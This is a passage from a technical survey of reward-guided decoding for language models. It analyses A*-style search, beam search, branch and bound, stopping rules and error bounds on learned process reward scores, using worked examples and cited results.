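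f(p) = U + 1 − s(p) = U + 1 − s(root) − U + D = h(root) + D.

The rises cancel. All prefixes share the same root, so the search ranks them only by how much their PRM scores have fallen in total. Since D never decreases, best-first search without any further limits would find the response with the smallest total fall in the sampled tree. (If the cost were the plain difference h(p) − h(pa), without the cut-off at zero, the falls would cancel too, and every prefix would have the same f.)

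The table compares four possible paths from a root with a score of 0.5.

| PRM scores after the root | g | h | f | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The path that stays at 0.5 ties for first place, ahead of the path that never drops below 0.9. The path with the highest final score comes last. At the first step, all candidates that score higher than the root are tied, whether they score 0.55 or 0.95.

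The ranking is also sensitive to noise. If the score for a sound solution alternates between 0.9 and 0.85, ten small falls add up to 0.5, the same penalty as a single drop from 0.9 to 0.4. Longer responses have more opportunities for such falls. A large fall may well be a sign of a mistake, so the ranking is not unreasonable, but it does not estimate how good the best completion will be.

The search in the experiments also has limits that the A* theorem does not account for. Each expansion samples 16 continuations in the main setting, but the search keeps only the first five prefixes to arrive at each depth and discards the rest regardless of score. A single expansion can therefore fill the next level, in which case expanding another prefix at the same depth as the first achieves nothing because there is no room for its continuations. At a maximum depth, the base model finishes the response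 without guidance.

Chatziveroglou tested the method on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition. A PRM with 7 billion parameters supplied the scores. The baselines used 64 samples. One baseline, particle filtering, extends many responses in parallel and repeatedly resamples them according to their PRM scores. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and then on AIME.

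| Base model | One response | Best-of-N | Particle filtering | A*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6 / 0.0 | 51.4 / 3.3 | 64.0 / 10.0 | 64.4 / 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 / 3.3 | 72.6 / 10.0 | 77.0 / 16.6 | 76.4 / 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 / 10.0 | 85.2 / 20.0 | 79.8 / 16.6 | 83.0 / 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 / 20.0 | 89.4 / 36.6 | 87.0 / 23.3 | 88.2 / 30.0 |

A*-Decoding clearly beat best-of-N with the Llama models, but best-of-N was more accurate with both Qwen models. With Llama, A*-Decoding and particle filtering scored almost the same. The 0.4-point lead on MATH500 is two problems, and the 3.3-point lead on AIME is one. On MATH500, the smallest Llama model nearly matched the 65.2% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with a single response. Chatziveroglou writes that Qwen3-1.7B surpassed OpenAI's o1 on MATH500, but in his own results, o1 scored 88.2% and Qwen3-1.7B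 scored 83.0%.

The evidence for efficiency is stronger. On MATH500, A*-Decoding generated 27% fewer tokens than best-of-N with Qwen3-1.7B and 31% fewer with Qwen3-8B, but its accuracy was one or two points lower. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 70% accuracy with about 8,000 tokens per problem, compared with 17,000 for best-of-N.

These gains are hard to attribute to A*. Raising the limit from five prefixes per depth to 10 or 20 made the results worse, although a higher limit brings the procedure closer to the search the theorem describes. Replacing the PRM with one of 1.5 billion parameters also reduced accuracy at every token budget, even though the heuristic was just as consistent. Chatziveroglou varied the sampling temperature, the PRM and the breadth limit, but did not compare his step cost with a plain ranking by PRM score, so the experiments don't show whether ranking by total falls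 helps.

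## What beam search guarantees when it discards candidates

Beam search needs less memory than A*, whose frontier keeps growing, because it permanently discards all but the k highest-scored prefixes at each depth, where k is the beam width. A discarded prefix may have been the only one that led to the best response. This can happen even if the score has no random error, meaning that a prefix always gets the same score.

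### The rank condition

The final beam contains a best response if and only if, at every depth, the k prefixes the search keeps include a prefix of a best response. In *Learning Linear Ranking Functions for Beam Search with Application to Planning*, Xu, Fern and Yoon (2009) train rankings to meet this condition, requiring that at least one node of a known good path stay in the beam until the search reaches the goal.

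*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for language models and splits it into two requirements. The right next token must be among the candidates at every step, and the prefix it creates must rank within the beam width. The decoder must then pick the best response from the final beam, so it also needs an accurate score for finished responses.

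The condition is hard to check in advance, because the competitors at each depth depend on which prefixes survived earlier. A simpler but stricter condition uses the rank of each prefix of the best response among all prefixes of the same depth in the full tree. If m is the worst of these ranks, every beam of width m or more finds the best response, because the search generates only some of the competitors in the full tree, and removing competitors cannot worsen a prefix's rank. A narrower beam may or may not find it, depending on which competitors it drops.

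He et al. use a beam that ranks prefixes by log probability and a reward model that scores only finished responses. They make the even stronger assumption that at every depth t, the best response's prefix is at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other prefix of that length, for some κ > 0. With κ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 150 after 50 tokens. Under this assumption m is 1, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would already find the best response. A wider beam helps only because their decoder has to estimate the probabilities from samples. They also construct a model that violates the assumption, where a beam of width 1 loses the best response with probability at least 3/4, however many samples it draws.

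### How dead ends fill the beam

Suppose the first step is either P or Q. P leads to the only correct response along a single path, and every prefix on that path scores 0.6. Q contains a mistake that no continuation can repair, but the score does not reflect it until the sixth step. Until then, each prefix that starts with Q has two continuations, and all of them score 0.7. From the sixth step on, they score 0.1.

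| Depth | Dead ends scoring 0.7 | Rank of the correct prefix | Beam of width 4 | Beam of width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Discards it | Keeps it |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | – | Keeps it |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | – | Discards it |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | – | – |

At depth 6 the correct prefix would have ranked first, but by then both beams contain only dead ends. A beam of width 17 succeeds. In general, if the mistake stays hidden for d steps, the beam needs a width of 2^(d−1) + 1, so no fixed width is enough for every tree. For d = 21, the required width is more than a million.

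A language model can easily crowd a beam this way, because it can word one faulty approach in many ways. The same crowding occurs in Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, which use exact average scores. Joo and Klabjan calculate how likely random score errors are to leave a beam with no viable prefix.

Best-first search would recover in this tree. It would expand all 31 dead ends that score 0.7 and then return to P, which is still on its frontier.

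Making the scores admissible does not help beam search. If we add 0.4 to the score of every unfinished prefix, the correct prefixes score 1.0 and the dead ends score 1.1. No prefix then scores below the value of its best completion, but the order is unchanged, so beam search discards the same prefixes.

### Why a wider beam can do worse

A wider beam has more places, but it also adds candidates that compete for them. In the next tree, the first step is either G, which scores 0.90, or H, which scores 0.80. G has one continuation, G1, which scores 0.65 and ends with a reward of 0.6. H has two continuations. H1 scores 0.75 and ends with a reward of 0.3, and H2 scores 0.70 and ends with a reward of 0.2.

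| Width | Beam after step 1 | Beam after step 2 | Best final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | G1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | G, H | H1, H2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | G, H | H1, H2, G1 | 0.6 |

With width 1, the search drops H before H can produce any competitors. With width 2, H survives and its two continuations displace G1 from the beam. The scores in this tree are admissible and consistent in the A* sense, so neither property prevents the problem.

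Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, call prefixes like H1 and H2 "cuckoo nodes", after the chicks that push other birds' eggs out of the nest. They call a width k *ill-behaved* if beam search returns a worse solution with width k than with width k − 1. They counted such widths in the 15-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. Across 100 starting positions and every width from 30 to 1,000, an average of 30% of widths were ill-behaved, with a median of 31% and a range of 5% to 44% between positions. Solutions still tended to improve across the range of widths, so a much wider beam usually helped, but adding a single place did not reliably help. Lemons and colleagues tested other puzzles too, but did not count ill-behaved widths in them.

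A wider beam can also do worse because the version they studied stops at the first depth where it finds any solution. The wider beam may find a poor solution at a shallow depth and stop, while a narrower one would have continued to a better solution further down.

Their remedy, monotonic beam search or *monobeam*, numbers the places in the beam and fills them in order. Place 1 goes to the best child of the prefix that previously held it. Place 2 goes to the best remaining child of the prefixes previously in places 1 and 2, and so on. A prefix can therefore never lose its place to the children of a prefix in a later place, and adding place k + 1 leaves the first k unchanged. In the tree above, monobeam of width 2 keeps G1 in place 1 and H1 in place 2, and reaches the reward of 0.6. The search continues until no prefix in the beam could lead to a better solution than the one it has found. Lemons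 and colleagues prove that, with an admissible heuristic, a wider beam never returns a worse solution.

The argument about places does not depend on any property of the score, so it could also apply to a decoder that uses a PRM. The decoder would have to run every place to the end of its response, rank the finished responses correctly, and draw the same candidates from a given prefix whatever the beam width.

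The drawback is that monobeam cannot simply keep the best k children. In the ordinary 15-puzzle, it took longer than beam search at the narrowest widths and found longer solutions, but the difference disappeared as the beam widened. In a block-stacking problem, it did clearly worse at widths up to 300. It did better in some versions of the 15-puzzle where tiles have different movement costs. In one of these, ordinary beam search did not solve all the positions at any of the eight widths tested, while monobeam solved them all at five of those widths. Monobeam can also waste places in the beam, because if place 1 holds a state with no children, that place stays empty for the rest of the search.

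### Pruning with a certificate

Branch and bound discards prefixes without risking the best response. It keeps track of the best finished response so far, the *incumbent*, and with an admissible score s it discards a prefix p only if

s(p) ≤ r(incumbent).

No completion of p can then beat the incumbent, which is why Stahlberg and Byrne's search for the most probable translation was exact.

Zhou and Hansen (2005), in *Beam-Stack Search*, call this admissible pruning and the beam's rule inadmissible pruning. Branch and bound compares the most that p could earn with a reward the search already has. A beam compares p with other unfinished prefixes, which may lead only to low rewards, so we can't infer anything about best(p) from p's low rank. When the beam of width 2 discarded G1, it had not found any finished response, and the two prefixes it kept led to rewards of only 0.3 and 0.2.

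If the score is admissible, beam search can still bound how far its response falls short of the best by storing one extra number, the highest score M among the prefixes it discarded. No completion of a discarded prefix can have a reward above M, so if the search returns a response with reward r, the best reward in the tree is at most the larger of r and M. In the example, M = 0.65 and r = 0.3, so the response is at most 0.35 short of the best. If M were no higher than r, the response would be provably the best.

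A decoder that samples its candidates can certify its result only within the tree it has sampled. To cover the full tree, it would also need a bound on the continuations it never generated, and the only available bound is the score of their parent. Some of these continuations start at the root, so M could not be lower than the root's score. The certificate would then guarantee only that no response can beat the upper bound for the whole tree.

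With a PRM, M is not a bound, because PRM scores can be too low. *Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) solves this problem for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. Its decoder searches for the likeliest repair with a beam guided by a learned diffusion model, but calculates its bounds from the code instead of the model. One bound comes from a dual problem, an optimisation problem in which every valid solution gives a lower bound on the cost of the best repair. The other uses a lower limit on the number of positions in which any two valid messages differ. Once either bound proves a repair optimal, the search can stop, however poor the learned guidance was. Reasoning in ordinary language has no comparable structure, so the only bound available is the maximum possible reward.

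### Going back to discarded prefixes

If M is higher than the reward of the returned response, a better response may exist, and the search has to go back to check. *Complete Anytime Beam Search* (Zhang, 1998) does this by repeating the whole search. Each round discards less than the one before, and the last uses only safe pruning, so it finds the best solution. On satisfiability and travelling-salesman problems, it reached good solutions sooner than the underlying search without a beam. Zhou and Hansen point out that the last round needs as much memory as the underlying search. The depth-first search in Zhang's experiments needs little memory, but beams are normally applied to breadth-first search, whose memory use typically grows exponentially with depth.

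Zhou and Hansen's method, beam-stack search, stores at most k prefixes per depth. For each depth, it also stores the range of scores it has admitted to the next depth. When it runs out of promising prefixes, it returns to the deepest point where it discarded prefixes, expands the same parents again, and admits the children in the next lower range of scores.

In the tree above, with width 2, the first pass is an ordinary beam search. It admits H1 and H2, discards G1, records that it has covered only scores above 0.65, and finds the response worth 0.3. It then expands G and H again and admits only children that score between 0.3 and 0.65. Only G1 does, and it leads to the response worth 0.6. No remaining range extends above 0.6, so the search ends with a proof that this response is the best.

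The method saves memory by doing more work. When Zhou and Hansen gave it a quarter of the memory that a search without backtracking needed, it expanded about 4 times as many states in a block-stacking problem and about 42 times as many in a logistics problem. In a problem where a robot carries balls between rooms, it failed to finish within 24 hours even with three quarters of the memory. Part of this extra work came from reaching the same state by several routes, which cannot happen in a tree of prefixes.

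A sampling decoder would also have to reproduce the same children when it expands a prefix again, by storing their text or reusing the random seed. The final proof of optimality requires an admissible score. With a PRM, returning to discarded candidates may well find a better response, but the decoder would have to exhaust the sampled tree to prove that nothing better remains.

A third option is to store every discarded prefix and accept a solution guaranteed to cost at most W times the minimum, as Thomas, Wissow and colleagues do in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*. They keep all unexpanded nodes in a list ordered by f = g + h, with an admissible h, so the lowest f on the list is a lower bound on the cost of the best solution. A node may enter the beam only if its f is at most W times this bound. When no candidate qualifies, a new beam starts from the node with the lowest f. In the 15-puzzle,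 a beam of width 64 needed less search than weighted A*, a standard method with the same guarantee, when W was 1.5 or more. With W close to 1, weighted A* was the best method tested. The stored list can grow as large as the frontier of A*, so this option gives up the beam's main advantage, which is its limited memory use.

### When beam search may stop early

Responses differ in length, so a beam often contains both finished and unfinished text. Stopping at the first finished response may miss a better one, but continuing to the length limit wastes computation. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) reports that two widely used software libraries stopped as soon as they had k finished responses and discarded the unfinished prefixes. This rule provides no guarantee, since one of those prefixes might have led to a better response.

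Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018), in *When to Finish?*, give a stopping rule for beam search that scores responses by log probability. The search keeps the best finished response and stops once no prefix in the beam has a higher log probability. Further tokens can only lower a prefix's log probability, so no continuation of the current beam can score higher than that response. Huang and colleagues call the result optimal "modulo beam size" because it is the best response this beam could have found, though not necessarily the best in the tree. At width 10, their search stopped three to five steps earlier than a common translation program and found translations with higher model scores.

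Meister and colleagues' best-first beam search saves more work by not searching depth by depth. It always expands the most probable prefix of any length, but no more than k of each length, and stops at the first finished response it selects. Adding a token never raises log probability, so the search reaches the prefixes of each length in order of score, and beam search would also have kept the ones it expands. On a German–English translation task, it reduced model calls per sentence from 229 to 169 at width 10, and from 9,770 to 1,168 at width 500, without changing the translations.

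Both methods depend on scores that cannot rise. Many translation systems add a bonus for each word because the most probable translations are too short, but this lets scores rise and invalidates both methods. Huang and colleagues fix their rule by applying the bonus only up to an expected length. If the bonus is 1.2 per word and the expected length is 20 words, a prefix of 15 words can gain at most 6 more. The search can stop once the best finished translation scores higher than every prefix would with its maximum gain added. On their development set, the best BLEU score rose from 32.2 without the bonus to 34.7 with it.

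Meister and colleagues state the general form of this rule: stop when

score(best finished response) ≥ score(p) + U(p) for every remaining prefix p,

where U(p) is the most that the score of p can still rise. For log probability, U is zero. They write that this also restores the guarantee for best-first beam search, but the limit on prefixes per length can still cause errors. Take a width of 2 and two prefixes of equal length. One scores 0.9 and has children scoring 0.8 and 0.7, and the other scores 0.5 and has a child scoring 0.95. Ordinary beam search keeps the children scoring 0.95 and 0.8. The best-first version takes the children scoring 0.8 and 0.7 before it expands the prefix scoring 0.5, so the limit for that length is already used up when the best child appears. A later stopping point doesn't bring that child back.

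A learned score can rise much further than a word bonus. Suppose the objective is log π(y) + 5·s(y), where s is a learned score between 0 and 1. A finished response has a log probability of −3.0 and a score of 0.4, for a total of −1.0. The best unfinished prefix has a log probability of −2.5 and a score of 0.2, for a total of −1.5. Huang and colleagues' original rule would stop the search here. But the prefix could finish a few tokens later with a log probability of −2.8 and a score of 0.9, for a total of 1.7.

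The safe rule must allow for any prefix still reaching a score of 1. The search can therefore stop only when log π(p) + 5 ≤ −1.0 for every prefix in the beam, so each must have a log probability of −6 or lower. If each further token has a probability of 0.9, the prefix in the example takes more than 30 tokens to reach −6. If the objective is the learned score alone, the search can stop early only if a finished response already has the maximum score.

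## Bounded score error: committing to a step against keeping alternatives

The guarantees so far need scores that are exact, correctly ordered or never too low. A learned score is at best close to the true value, so suppose that it is never off by more than a fixed amount ε:

|s(p) − best(p)| ≤ ε for every unfinished prefix p, and s(y) = r(y) for every finished response y.

The reward a search can lose then depends on whether it can return to prefixes it passed over. With responses of 20 steps and ε = 0.02, greedy guidance can lose 0.76, while best-first search never loses more than 0.02.

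### Greedy guidance can lose 2ε at every step but the last

Let every response have H steps. Suppose that greedy guidance is at the prefix p and moves to the child c, although the best completion of p goes through another child, c*. If both children are unfinished, then

best(c) ≥ s(c) − ε ≥ s(c*) − ε ≥ best(c*) − 2ε = best(p) − 2ε.

Each score is off by at most ε, and c scored at least as high as c*, so one step lowers the best reachable reward by at most 2ε. At the last step, the children are finished responses with exact scores, so greedy guidance picks the best one and loses nothing. The total loss over H steps is therefore at most 2ε(H − 1), which is 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 in the example.

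Greedy guidance can lose this full amount, as the following tree shows. Each of the first 19 steps is a choice between a correct child, which leads along a single path to the best reward still reachable, and a wrong child, which lowers that reward by 0.04. The score underrates every correct child by 0.02 and overrates every wrong child by 0.02, so the two receive the same score.

| Step | Best reward through the right child | Best reward through the wrong child | Score of both |
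|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

If every tie goes to the wrong child, greedy guidance ends with a reward of 0.24 instead of 1. The example doesn't depend on ties, because making each wrong child very slightly better would put it ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound reaches 1 at 26 steps and is uninformative from then on.

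Right-or-wrong rewards are an exception. If ε is below 0.5, every viable prefix scores above 0.5 and every other prefix scores below it. Greedy guidance therefore keeps the prefix viable at every step, however long the response is.

Reinforcement learning has a well-known version of this bound. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, study an agent that acts greedily on a value function whose error is at most ε everywhere. Later rewards count less by a factor of γ per step, and the process never ends. They prove that the agent loses at most

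2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, this is 38ε, or 0.76 for ε = 0.02. It matches the 20-step tree exactly because setting H = 1/(1 − γ) gives γ/(1 − γ) = H − 1. Decoding has no discount, and the formula is infinite at γ = 1, so the length limit has to replace the discount. Mastin and Jaillet cite similar bounds for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps.

### Best-first search loses at most ε in all

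The proof is nearly the same as for admissible scores. Let y* be a best response and R its reward. Until the search stops, the frontier contains y* or one of its prefixes. Call that item p. Since y* completes p, best(p) = R and s(p) ≥ R − ε. When the search takes a finished response y from the frontier, nothing on the frontier scores higher, so

r(y) = s(y) ≥ s(p) ≥ R − ε.

This bound does not depend on the length of the response. The search can follow a misleading score down a wrong branch, but the right prefix stays on the frontier. In the tree above, suppose best-first search also expands the wrong child first. The wrong child's two children score only 0.94, so the search returns to the right child, which still scores 0.98. Every later prefix on that path can lead to a reward of 1 and so scores at least 0.98, so the search follows the path to the end. It expands 21 prefixes, one more than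 greedy guidance, and loses no reward.

The search can lose the full ε. If a prefix of the best response scores 0.98 and a competing response earns exactly 0.98, the search may take the competitor and stop.

If a learned model with error ε also scores the finished responses, best-first search can lose 2ε and greedy guidance can lose 2εH. In the example, these losses are 0.04 and 0.80.

### Only underestimates on one path cost quality

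The proof for best-first search uses the error bound only for the prefixes of y*, and only in one direction. For any scores at all, provided that finished responses have exact ones, the loss is at most

the largest value of R − s(p) among the prefixes p of y*,

or zero if none of them scores below R. If there are several best responses, the one with the smallest such shortfall sets the bound. No error anywhere else in the tree can make the result worse than this.

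*The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh, Dinh and colleagues, 2012) proves the same result for costs, where the harmful error is an overestimate. If the heuristic is at most α times the true remaining cost along one optimal path, A* finds a solution that costs at most α times the minimum. The paper is a longer version of the 2007 work on A* in trees with many solutions, and it sets separate limits for overestimates and underestimates.

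An older result bounds the loss of A* by the total inconsistency along an optimal path, excluding the first step. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) uses this bound to study learned heuristics. In decoding, the total inconsistency is the sum of all rises in the score on the way to y*. If the scores after the first step are 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, and the final reward is 1, the rises add up to 0.8, while the largest shortfall is 0.5. In a tree with all its reward at the end, the largest shortfall never exceeds the total inconsistency, because the score has to climb from its lowest point back to the final reward R.

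One-sidedness also helps a decoder that samples its candidates. Like admissibility, a limit on underestimates carries over from the full tree to the sampled tree, so best-first search comes within ε of the best response built from sampled steps. The greedy bound does not carry over, because a prefix can deserve a high score for a continuation that the base model then does not generate, and greedy guidance has already discarded the alternatives.

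Overestimates elsewhere slow the search. Under the two-sided error bound, best-first search expands a prefix only if it scores at least R − ε, so some completion of that prefix must earn at least R − 2ε, or R − 0.04 in the example. But if every response in a tree with two options per step earns at least R − 0.04, the search may expand all 2^20 − 1 unfinished prefixes, about a million, while greedy guidance expands 20 and loses at most 0.04.

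### When the error bound holds only with high probability

A test on a sample of prefixes can suggest that large errors are rare, but not that they never happen. Rarity is enough for a weaker guarantee. A response of H steps has H unfinished prefixes, counting the bare prompt. Suppose that, for each prefix of y*, the score has a probability of at most δ of being more than ε too low. The chance of at least one such error is at most the sum of the H separate chances, so best-first search loses at most ε with probability at least

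1 − Hδ.

With H = 20 and δ = 0.01, this is 80%. A guarantee of 95% would require δ = 0.0025. The guarantee holds even if the errors are not independent. If they are independent, the probability of having none is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and if they always occur together it is 99%.

The same argument is much weaker for greedy guidance, because it has to cover errors in both directions in every score the decoder compares. With six candidates at each of the first 19 steps, there are 114 scores. At δ = 0.01, their chances of being inaccurate add up to more than 1, so the argument guarantees nothing. Even if the errors are independent, the chance that all 114 scores are accurate is 32%, and greedy guidance could still lose 0.76 when they are.

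The result applies to a PRM only if the probability δ holds for prefixes of the *best* response. That response may well be unusual, and a PRM tested on typical text from the base model may be less reliable on unusual solutions.

### Weighted A*

Planners often give up some quality on purpose to save time. Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, ranked nodes by

(1 − ω)·g(n) + ω·h(n), with ω between 0 and 1.

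At ω = 0.5, this gives the same order as A*, and at ω = 1 only the heuristic counts. Dividing by 1 − ω gives the usual form of *weighted A\**:

f(n) = g(n) + W·h(n), where W = ω/(1 − ω).

If h is admissible, W·h is at most W times the true remaining cost. The one-path result then implies that the solution's cost is at most W times the minimum. With W = 1.5 and a shortest route of 20 moves, the search returns a route of at most 30 moves.

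The weight usually saves time because h shrinks as the search approaches the goal, so a larger W steers the search towards nodes closer to the goal. In Pohl's experiments with the 15-puzzle, raising ω made the search narrower and the solutions longer. But the saving is not guaranteed. Pohl proves that, on a graph with a single solution path, the worst case for ω = 1 is at least as bad as the worst case for A*.

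Decoding with an outcome reward has no g to balance against the score. If rewards are positive and the original scores are admissible, multiplying the score of every unfinished prefix by 0.9 guarantees a response with at least 90% of the best reward. The search can then stop sooner, but it doesn't reach a finished response any faster, because the unfinished prefixes stay in the same order.

A penalty that shrinks with depth would do both. In the earlier example, each of ten steps had two equally good wordings, and a small excess in every score made the search expand all 1,023 unfinished prefixes. If that excess is 0.001, subtracting 0.01 from the score at the root, 0.009 after one step, 0.008 after two and so on makes longer prefixes outrank shorter ones. The search then finishes after ten expansions, provided it prefers longer text when scores tie. Since the penalty never exceeds 0.01, the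 one-path bound limits the loss to less than 0.01, and the actual loss in this tree is zero.

### How heuristic error affects search time

The bound on quality does not prevent a search from running for an extremely long time. Classical work on search time mostly assumes a tree with a fixed number of children per node, steps of equal cost and a single goal.

| Error of the heuristic | Expansions as the solution gets longer |
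|---|---|
| At most a constant | Linear growth |
| At most proportional to the logarithm of the remaining distance | Polynomial growth |
| A constant fraction of the remaining distance | Exponential growth |

Pohl's 1970 paper gives the exact worst case behind the linear result, for a binary tree with a goal k steps away and an error of at most e steps:

2^e · k + 1 expansions.

Each step off the solution path adds one step to the distance travelled and one to the distance remaining, raising f by 2. An error of up to e in either direction can hide a difference of at most 2e, so the search can go about e steps into each wrong branch before it turns back. *Analysis of Heuristic Search Models* (Sudkamp and Shanahan, 1987) compared the worst-case formula with simulations in which errors were random. For e = 5 and a 25-step path, the worst case is 801 expansions and the simulated average was 71.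 For a 200-step path, the figures were 6,401 and 700.

Helmert and Röger credit the polynomial result to a 1977 paper by Gaschnig. Gaschnig's 1979 thesis covers the exponential case, again for the worst arrangement of errors. Huyn, Dechter and Pearl showed in 1980 that the average case can be exponential too. Pearl (1981) summarises the result in *Heuristic Search Theory*, where growth is exponential if, at every node, the relative error exceeds some fixed level with probability greater than 1/m, where m is the number of children. Each node then has, on average, more than one child that looks far better than it is, and these nodes multiply with depth. A larger m makes the condition easier to meet. With six children per node, large errors at just over one node in six are enough.

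Long responses are therefore affected most if errors grow with the number of steps remaining. With two children per node and relative error limits that add up to 0.1, the first term of the earlier bound on expansions is 8 for 20 steps and about 2.1 million for 200 steps. In experiments on packing items into a knapsack, Dinh and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of expansions rose roughly linearly with the heuristic's error limit.

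As the robot problem showed, even constant errors can lead to a lot of search when there are many good solutions. Sudkamp and Shanahan prove that the worst case becomes exponential if every node on an optimal path has at least two children on optimal paths. In their simulations, random errors also produced exponential growth.

Heuristic errors do more harm when steps have little or no cost. Wilt and Ruml (2011) show in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* that an error of size e can force A* to generate at least b^(e/2c) extra nodes, where c is the lowest step cost and b is the number of steps with that cost available at each node. With b = 2 and e = 1, this is 32 nodes for c = 0.1 and about 10^15 for c = 0.01. The theorem assumes that the heuristic changes by no more than the cost of each step and that the branch has no dead ends or duplicates.

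In decoding with an outcome reward, every step before the last has zero cost. Benton, Talamadupula and colleagues (2010), in *G-Value Plateaus*, study this case in planning, where the aim is to finish a set of tasks as early as possible. Adding a short task alongside a longer one doesn't change the finishing time, so g stays the same. They prove that if an admissible heuristic always underestimates the remaining cost, then on a plateau of equal g, A* must expand every state that leads to an optimal plan. In decoding, all unfinished prefixes form a single plateau, so A* with such a heuristic would have to expand every unfinished prefix of every best response.

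Benton and colleagues found that a planner that ranked states by finishing time alone solved 103 competition problems. It solved 144 when they added a small multiple of the estimated total duration of the remaining tasks to the finishing time.

The base model's log probability can supply the cost of each decoding step. Suppose the objective is log π(y) + w·r(y), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the scores are admissible and never above 1. If the best response y* has reward 1, A* expands a prefix only if it is at least as probable as y*. The probabilities of all prefixes of one length sum to at most 1, so at most 1/π(y*) of them can be expanded. For 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, that is about 38,000 prefixes per length, compared with 2^100 possible responses in a tree with two options per step. However, it also takes 38,000 samples on average to draw y* from the base model, so this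 bound alone doesn't guarantee any advantage over sampling.

### Do learned scores have a known error bound?

No PRM discussed here has a known uniform ε. Singh and Yee acknowledge the same problem for value functions, where computing ε requires the optimal values and there are few guarantees that learning makes ε small.

They do give an upper bound that doesn't require the optimal values. In decoding, it depends on the gap between a prefix's score and the highest score among its children. If this gap is never more than d, the error in the score of a prefix with t steps to go is at most t·d, because scores at the leaves are exact and each step back towards the root adds at most d. If d is 0.001, the error stays below 0.02 for a prefix with 19 steps to go. But the gap must be at most d at every prefix in the tree, and checking a sample of prefixes cannot establish that.

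Showing that ε is large is much easier. The best-completion value never rises along a response, so if the score rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the errors at those two prefixes add up to at least 0.45, and ε must be at least 0.225. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct response gives the exact error at each of its prefixes, because they all have a best-completion value of 1. A PRM that scores one of them at 0.3 has an error of 0.7 there. Subtracting the lowest step score on a correct response from 1 therefore directly measures the error that matters for best-first search.

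A score that exactly matches the average-completion value can have a large ε. In Example C.1 from the section on average continuations, the completions of prefix 0 have an average value of 0.0625 and a best value of 1. The one-path bound allows a loss of up to 0.9375, and best-first search loses 0.875.

A score with a small enough error bound may also be impossible to compute efficiently. If a score for right-or-wrong tasks had ε below 0.5 and could be computed in polynomial time, greedy guidance would solve every solvable task in H steps. When finding a solution is NP-hard, such a score can exist only if P = NP. Helmert and Röger make a similar point about planning heuristics with constant error. Without a length limit, the score may not be computable at all, since Pohl proves that some infinite problem domains have no computable heuristic with bounded error. A learned score can still be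 accurate on the tasks people give it, but showing this requires evidence about those tasks.

Theories of guided decoding assume a bound on the score's error. Rohatgi and colleagues assume in one theorem that the error stays within a fixed factor at every prefix. He and colleagues, whose reward model scores finished responses, assume that its average squared error under the base model is small. A small average can still hide large errors on rare responses. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0004 is compatible with an error of 1 on one response in 2,500. He and colleagues therefore make a separate assumption about the error at the best response.

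Learning theory can bound the expected loss on new problems instead. Sakaue and Oki consider heuristics with a separate adjustable value for each of the n nodes in a graph. After training on N problems, the expected loss is at most the average training loss plus a term that grows like n/√N. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) reduces the number of training problems needed from order n² to order n log n. Both requirements grow with the size of the graph, and a tree with two options at each of 20 steps already has about two million nodes. One with 100 steps has about 10^30.

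## Random score error and the limits of wider search

The error bounds so far limit how wrong any single score can be. If errors are random, the largest error grows as a search compares more scores, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose score is too high. This effect is called *selection bias*.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose N prefixes are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the N scores is too high by an average of 1.42σ when N = 8 and 2.51σ when N = 100. For large N the excess is roughly σ√(2 ln N), so it grows slowly but without limit.

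Now add one correct prefix whose true value is 2σ above that of all the others.

| Wrong prefixes | Average of their highest score | Chance that the correct prefix scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 92% |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 69% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 12% |

The correct prefix scores 2σ on average, so it usually has the highest score among 8 wrong prefixes, but with 100 wrong prefixes at least one usually scores higher. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would pick the correct prefix from among 100 wrong ones about 1% of the time.

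The table also assumes that a larger pool adds only wrong prefixes. If each sampled prefix instead has a 10% chance of being correct, and correct prefixes have the same 2σ lead, the top-scored prefix is correct 10% of the time in a pool of one, 44% in a pool of 8 and 92% in a pool of 100. A larger pool helps here because its top score is higher on average, and with this kind of noise a higher score always makes a prefix more likely to be correct.

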